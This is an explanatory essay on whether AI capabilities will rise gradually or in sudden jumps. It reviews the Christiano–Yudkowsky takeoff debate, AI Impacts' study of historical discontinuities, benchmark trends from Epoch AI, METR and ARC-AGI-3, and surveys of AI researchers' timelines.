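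Christiano's reply shows that the chimpanzee case doesn't make a jump likely, but it doesn't rule out the possibility Yudkowsky was defending, that a small change in design can raise abilities very steeply. Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had acquired an odd, shallow kind of generality that no animal ever had. He took this as a sign that machine learning, at least for models of that type, follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

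### A missing insight

A jump could also come from finding a single missing idea that quickly turns weak AI into general AI. Hanson had doubted in 2008 that any such idea existed. Christiano agreed that technologies rarely depend on a single "secret sauce", and thought past successes in AI had relied relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for their best historical examples.

Yudkowsky offered several examples of abrupt progress. The Wright brothers focused on stability and built a wind tunnel, and their aircraft flew after earlier ones had failed. The transformer, a design for neural networks, was the key to predicting text. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology. The company's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than specialists had expected, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them.

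Some of these examples fit the claim badly. By Yudkowsky's own account, AlphaFold 2 combined many pieces that probably had precedents elsewhere, and DeepMind's advantage was that nobody else knew how to put them together. That is evidence that one skilled organisation can pull ahead of everyone else in a field, but weaker evidence for a single missing idea. AlphaGo has a similar explanation, because Go programming had been a small field until a large, well-funded team entered it. Christiano expected quick gains whenever somebody first spends serious money on a neglected problem, but he expected so much money to be going into AGI already that no newcomer could make gains this way.

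A later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, makes an extreme version of the missing-insight argument. It predicts that a new kind of AI, different from language models, will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with between zero and 30 person-years of research. Forecasts based on language models put the same progress at millions of person-years. The essay accepts that language models have not developed this way, so their record can't refute the prediction. Nobody can confirm it either until the new kind of AI appears, so for now it rests on theories about how such a system would work. The dispute over a missing insight is therefore largely about whether the most powerful AI will come from today's methods or from something else, and Christiano's reply is strongest if today's methods are enough.

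### A threshold in self-improvement

Christiano applied much of his usual reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops have thresholds, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. Suppose the reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each produces on average *k* neutrons in the next generation. After 5,000 generations, there are about 7 neutrons if *k* is 0.999 and about 148,000 if *k* is 1.001. A 0.2 percent difference in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Similarly, an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might precede a great one by a month, or possibly an hour.

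The arithmetic is right, but it reveals little about how long the change would take. Just above the threshold, growth per generation is very slow. With *k* at 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A reactor explodes because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one trip around the AI loop took a month, 693 trips would take 58 years. How abrupt the change would be depends on how long each trip takes and how quickly *k* rises, and the comparison with neutrons doesn't determine either.

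Christiano also argued that improvement does not begin at the threshold, because human researchers are already making AI better at a steady rate and AI adds to their work. He expected AI to overtake them when it was contributing about as much as they were, at which point AI systems might take roughly a year to become twice as useful. He thought it would be strange if AI overtook them only once it could double its own ability in ten seconds. After that point, the pace would still rise sharply. Once AI had doubled the whole field's speed, it might double it again in six months, and then again in three.

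So Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the end of the process than about how much would happen before it. Christiano described a case in which he would expect a hard takeoff. People might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or be unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. The help AI could have given gradually would then arrive all at once. Yudkowsky argued that if some human gatekeeper always slowed the work down, the period in which people and AI together moved twice as fast might never come. Christiano agreed that his prediction would be wrong in that case.

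Another version of the threshold concerns "universality", the ability to keep learning almost anything, given enough time. Christiano expected designers to give up speed or economy to get universality as soon as they could, so the first universal systems would be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible but thought it didn't show that the step from weak to powerful systems would take years, because the builders could multiply a system's computing power by a hundred as soon as they saw that it worked.

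### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to his rule. Nobody built a bomb with a tenth of an atomic bomb's power before building an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky added that the first self-sustaining reactor, at the University of Chicago, did have a precursor because the same pile was almost critical an hour earlier, but this precursor had no practical value.

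The size of the jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), a study of past technologies, found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. It found no clear evidence of progress in energy per dollar, although its cost data were weak. The jump in energy per kilogram still had enormous military consequences, because an air force can carry only a limited weight of bombs.

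Christiano replied that physics gave a specific reason to expect this jump. A chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't, and it releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff by a similarly strong argument about AI. Yudkowsky thought that human evolution came close to being one. Nuclear weapons do prove that a technology can jump, even one that decides wars. The arguments over insight and self-improvement also left open whether AI has an equivalent of critical mass.

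### The AI Impacts study of past technologies

Behind these exchanges was a disagreement about which side had the burden of proof. Christiano went through the arguments for a jump, found each compatible with continuous change, and kept continuous change as his default. Yudkowsky asked what readers would make of an essay that did the reverse, taking fast takeoff as the default and showing only that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. One way to choose a default is to count how often technologies have advanced in jumps.

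Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched for cases in which progress might have been discontinuous, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people. The magazine Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each case they looked for a measure with a historical record, such as the length of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic or the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They ended up with 21 case studies and 38 trends.

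AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. In their worked example, a technology improves by two units a year and reaches 600 units. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They also made a subjective judgment about whether each one was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

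| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for all 14 discontinuities in the last row, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Grace (2020) also reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that another five events caused robust discontinuities of between ten and 100 years.

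The 12 trends in the last row are 32 percent of the total. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers chose trends where they suspected jumps and paid people to suggest examples. The researchers also examined some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside it, a smaller bias in the other direction.

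Whether the selection makes the figure misleading for AI depends on which technologies AI resembles. Someone already persuaded by the arguments for a jump could say that AI belongs among the suspected cases, which would make the unadjusted figure the fair comparison. Even so, a jump in a particular period is less likely than a jump somewhere in a long history. The average trend in the study had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year, which implies about a 3 percent chance of one in any given 30 years.

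Measuring jumps in years also has drawbacks. The result can depend heavily on the curve drawn through the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was hyperbolic. A nearly flat trend also makes even a small improvement look enormous. Columbus's second voyage averaged under six knots, yet it counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

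Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every year, a system has to be about a thousand times better than the trend predicts to count as a ten-year discontinuity. The study found no discontinuity of that size in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, the neural network that started the boom in deep learning, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though that comparison used only two years of earlier results. Neither finding rules out a jump of two or three years, which would be small compared with the telegraph's but could decide which company or country leads if rivals are normally six months apart.

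The study also found that a jump can coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1987, new materials raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the previous rate. Around the same time, the rate of improvement rose from about 0.4 degrees a year to 5.7. Someone who prepared only for the jump would have missed the larger effect of the faster growth that followed.

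The results support Christiano's default of expecting gradual change from an ordinary technology over a typical few decades. They also show that large jumps happen, so a good, specific reason to expect one in AI could outweigh that default.

### The 2021 exchange over predictions

In harsh comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the kind who had believed Hanson in 2008 and been caught unprepared by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. In his published conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that one can't say this without having made predictions. He thought that events between 2015 and 2020 had gone against Yudkowsky's view, and offered to bet on almost anything that would happen by 2025.

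Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view seemed to allow anything until just before the end. Yudkowsky more or less agreed that his confident claims concerned a later stage. He compared AI to a rocket that passes through turbulence before it leaves the atmosphere, and said he knew more about what happens above it. He expected sharp jumps of some kind on the way but would not say where.

Yudkowsky also questioned how to test Christiano's prediction that AI would at some point make AI research twice as fast, well before it could do everything alone. For example, a narrow program might help lay out a computer chip, and researchers using the chip might then write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said this would count only if the entire field moved twice as fast, with all its real bottlenecks included. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure the speed of a field. Christiano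 suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how much results improve for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky thought these measures would be interesting but might have nothing to do with anything important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement about spending. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the total to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said his model pretty much ruled this out.

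Other attempts to agree on a bet failed. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed events that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, or a model that expensive before the dangerous period arrived. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also records his offer to bet on economic growth. He gave more than a 25 percent chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. But Yudkowsky expected the world to end first, and he could collect any winnings only shortly before that happened.

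This last difficulty was serious because both men predicted the near future mainly by extending existing trends, and so agreed about most of it. Their predictions diverged at a point after which, if Yudkowsky was right, no one would be alive to compare them.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to state a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students in the world attempt six very hard problems over two days. A gold medal usually takes about five complete solutions, though four are enough in some years. In November 2021 Christiano first put the chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 below 4 percent. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised this to 8 percent, for an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Christiano separately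 gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, used no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Some people were unsure whether the forecasts covered all of 2025 or only systems built before the contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano preferred the stricter wording. The market resolved to "yes", and he confirmed the result. The medal did not settle the forecast about the hardest problem, because a contestant can win gold without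 solving it.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two equally and treated the forecasts as a fair test of their views should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because his 92 percent is only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84 percent. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that even a factor of two was far too much for a question neither man had thought much about, and suggested 1.05, and Christiano basically agreed.

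He had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimated chance of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40. The first change is surprisingly large, since he thought the test uninformative because he had never worked on automated theorem proving, the field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it. His own theory allows rapid progress in a neglected field once money arrives, so a gold medal contradicted his guess about mathematics more clearly than his theory.

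The result is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff. Both forecasts concerned the date by which AI would reach a fixed level, and either a steep, smooth rise or a sudden jump could have reached it by 2025. An AI had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold, and Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would not surprise him. Many other people expected quicker progress than either man did. Early in 2022, the prediction market stood at 58 percent before one participant, who thought that was too high, bet it down to 40.

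How OpenAI reached gold may be more relevant to Yudkowsky's older argument with Hanson. The company said its model was a general one that did not rely on task-specific methods. If so, one method had improved performance across many kinds of problem, as Yudkowsky had expected and Hanson had not. To distinguish their own views, Christiano and Yudkowsky would have had to forecast how long AI would take to improve from the level of a weak contestant to that of the best, and neither put a number on that in 2021.

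## 2020 to 2026: whether measured capabilities rose smoothly or in jumps

### Scaling laws

Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast the near future by extending trends. One of the most precise trends available to them in 2021 came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Loss measures the model's errors in predicting the next word in a text, the task it is trained on. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next.

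In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by the same percentage. If ten times the computing power cuts loss by 10 percent, a thousand times the power cuts it by about 27 percent. The curve has no jumps, so a company can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude in both language and vision, but researchers still disagree about its cause. A popular suggestion is that it comes from power laws already present in the training data. In ordinary text, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Without an accepted explanation, nobody can work out from theory how far the curve will continue.

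Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a small fall could come from slightly better predictions across all of it or from a model learning one skill, such as addition.

### Abilities that appeared abruptly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called "emergent", were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then do far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among these abilities. If Wei and colleagues were right, a company could accurately predict a new model's loss without knowing what the model would be able to do.

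Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model's chance of getting a step right is the same for each, and the answer earns a mark only if all ten are right. The chance of a mark is then the chance for one step, multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
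|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50 to 80 percent adds only 11 points to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds another 49. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Small tests make progress look even more sudden, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

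A pass mark can have the same effect without any multiplication. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises by the same amount each time its scale grows by a fixed factor, but the test records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although nothing unusual happens to the model there.

The jump still matters despite this reply. A program with one wrong line may not run, and one false step can invalidate a proof. A user who needs a fully correct answer gets very little from a model that succeeds 11 percent of the time and a great deal from one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. The reply does suggest that people could have predicted the change by measuring single steps, if they knew which steps the task needed. Where users can easily find and fix mistakes, a partly correct answer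 has some value, so usefulness rises more gradually than the final score.

### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Some abrupt changes persist when researchers switch to continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it used the probability a model gave the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three improved markedly once training loss fell below a certain level. Since loss is predictable, a company that knew this level could predict when the ability would appear, but it would normally learn the level only after some model had crossed it.

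Chance also affects how well a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous score, the models fell into separate high-scoring and low-scoring clusters. The average score can rise smoothly as more models land in the high-scoring cluster, even if few individual models score near the average.

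*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which performance stays discontinuous whatever the metric, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. It also criticizes the statistical test behind the 2023 reply. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the test does not count the ability as emergent, even though the score rises 70 points between the last two models.

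So the scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. The others involve small models or single tasks, and none shows a sudden rise in overall ability. Testing for such a rise requires a measure that covers many tasks over many years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests are useful for only a short time, because every model fails at first and a few years later every leading model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks as more capable if it does well on hard tests, and a test ranks as harder if capable models do badly on it. The calculation estimates capability and difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

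The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, a model two units above it succeeds 88 percent of the time, and a model two units below it succeeds 12 percent of the time.

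Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the five groups of tests as coding, mathematics, agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps), knowledge and writing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that ability rose roughly in a straight line over time. The method does not use dates, so it does not assume this trend. However, using data reaching back to December 2021, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain.

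Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. The dates match only roughly, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated breakpoint. The estimated date also depends on the method, because Epoch AI looked for a single breakpoint and acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

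By November 2026 the best score had reached 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year. This is faster than 15 points a year, but the figure depends heavily on one new model, and Epoch AI's regular recalculations can move a score by a few points.

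A high score on the index does not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It expresses that length in human working time, which has a natural meaning that points on the index lack. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

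METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is four hours and its 80 percent horizon is one hour, and the curve predicts 20 percent success on 16-hour tasks.

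The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error, but together they produced a steeper trend. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives a tenfold rise per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Globaia, which starts its trend line in 2023, gives a doubling every 129 days, or about sevenfold growth per year. The estimated growth rate therefore depends a good deal on the choice of tasks and starting date, but the newer estimates all show faster growth than a doubling every seven months.

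The latest model on METR's chart is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, and METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that to locate it. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that is still a small number. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the horizon by many hours.

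A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do a day of an employee's job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. When METR judged the quality of the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

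### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test how well AI copes with something new. A model gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's new model. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called the model a "meaningful step change".

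OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July. Scores therefore rose very steeply in under six months, with at least these two intermediate results.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness. Even when the testers turned off Astra's reasoning setting, it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

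About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that changing two settings tripled Sol's score. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but OpenAI found that Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. The March models might also have done much better with a harness that let them keep theirs. Part of the rise in scores on the Standard harness may therefore come from better note-taking rather than a better grasp of unfamiliar games.

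### Three readings of the record

Three descriptions of this record are common, and they make different predictions.

| Reading | Prediction | Measurements that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One smooth trend | A line fitted to early scores keeps predicting later ones | Later models move further and further above the line |
| A smooth trend that became steeper | Scores follow one line up to a bend and a steeper line after it | The slope returns to its old value, or keeps rising |
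| Jumps on single tasks beneath a smooth average | Models go from near failure to near success on many tasks, at different dates | Continuous scores on single tasks rise as steadily as the average |

Jumps on single tasks can occur whether overall capability rises smoothly or in jumps. Suppose an index averages the scores on 50 tasks, and each score jumps from 0 to 100 in a single day. If one score jumps each month, the average rises by two points a month for about four years, which is close to a straight line.

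In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had followed one smooth trend, using four measures: its main index, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. It fitted eight curves to the scores available at a given date, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward predicted scores less accurately than curves that speed up. On the main index, extending the earlier rate of 8 points a year from April 2024 would give a gain of 16 points in two years, while the newer rate gives 30.

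WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check could still follow a single trend.

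**A steeper trend.** On those three measures, the best predictions came from fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. So the best evidence that a smooth trend became steeper also includes a one-off jump, which coincided with a new training method. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the growth rate precisely. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, but that comparison ended in March 2025, too early to include most reasoning models.

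If the trend steepened only once, the slope should have stayed about the same since then. The main evidence against this comes from one company, Anthropic, whose models METR examined between August and October 2026, including some unreleased ones. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

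That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. The 1.4 figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, or too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the tests. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

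In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. A second steepening is now a reasonable guess for Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. Scores from several companies over the next year would be a much better test, particularly on tasks that none of them had trained for.

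METR fits a smooth curve to its data, but the results on individual tasks hint at jumps. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These scores are pass-or-fail, however, so the objection from 2023 applies to them too.

A clearer case comes from tests in which a model must answer at once, without writing out any working. A forecast based on one such set of tasks, using data from 2019 to April 2026, put time horizons at more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, which appeared in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast for 2028. The estimate is rough because the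 test had few tasks hard enough for Astra, but at 30 minutes the model would be three or four years ahead of the forecast. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity, but it would still be a big lead in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

ARC-AGI-3 also fits this reading, subject to the reservation about harnesses. To refute the reading, researchers would have to score partial progress on many individual tasks and find that successive models improved on each about as evenly as they did on the index. Nobody has published such a record for frontier models over several years. The available evidence suggests that the trend steepened in programming and mathematics, and that progress on the individual tasks behind it was much more uneven.

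### Why a break could still come

An average can rise smoothly even if individual tasks jump, as long as the jumps happen at different times. In the example with 50 tasks, if 20 jumped in the same month, the index would rise by 40 points instead of two. A new method that improved many abilities at once could have this effect. The arrival of reasoning models had a mild version of it, with three measures shifting within a few months of each other. A trend line reflects the methods that produced it, so it gives little information about untried methods, such as the new kind of AI that *Foom & Doom 1* predicts.

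Feedback could also speed up progress without any new idea. As Yudkowsky's reactor example showed, a process just below its threshold looks much like one just above it for many generations. If AI's contribution to AI research crossed such a threshold, earlier scores would show little sign of it. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that his confident claims concerned a late stage, so the steady rise of an index up to 2026 counts only slightly against him. It counts more in favour of Christiano, whose expectation of gradual change in those years could have proved wrong.

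These measures might miss a break in the trend. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, a slightly better model and a vastly better one receive almost the same score, and METR's time-horizon tests are already close to that point. A company might also keep its best model for its own use, so a jump would appear in public data only when the model was released, several months late. Even steady progress appears as a series of steps when models are released only occasionally, so a single large step is weak evidence of a break. Evaluators would be more likely to notice a break early if they regularly tested unreleased models on hard new tasks, gave credit for partial progress, and watched for sharp improvement on many tasks at once.

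## 2022 to 2025: from whether to how fast

As AI's test scores rose, most forecasts of human-level AI moved to earlier dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord repeats the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that what counts as a "short" or "long" timeline has changed. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now many people on the cautious side of the debate expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

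This is the best evidence that the debate has moved from whether to how fast. Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller change, because the typical respondent already predicted human-level AI this century. Some well-known critics still dispute whether today's methods can produce AGI, or whether AGI would transform society.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for the possibility of events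 such as a large war. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this definition a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks.

Another question asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
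| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. In eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 reflect an earlier forecast date. Most of that shift came between the 2022 survey, which preceded ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, which followed it. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only about a year, and the date for automating every occupation had moved later.

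The pool of respondents also changed. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. For the 2024 survey, they sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts did not release the 2024 results until September 2026, and the answers predate GPT-5 and every later model.

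An earlier poll makes the shift look smaller still. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median date for an even chance of human-level AI between about 2040 and 2050, a range that includes the 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey. The two polls used different samples and questions, and the older one may have attracted people who already took the idea seriously. About 68 percent of its respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, according to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*. Still, some groups of experts had already expected human-level AI by the 2040s, and comparing only the four AI Impacts surveys would hide this.

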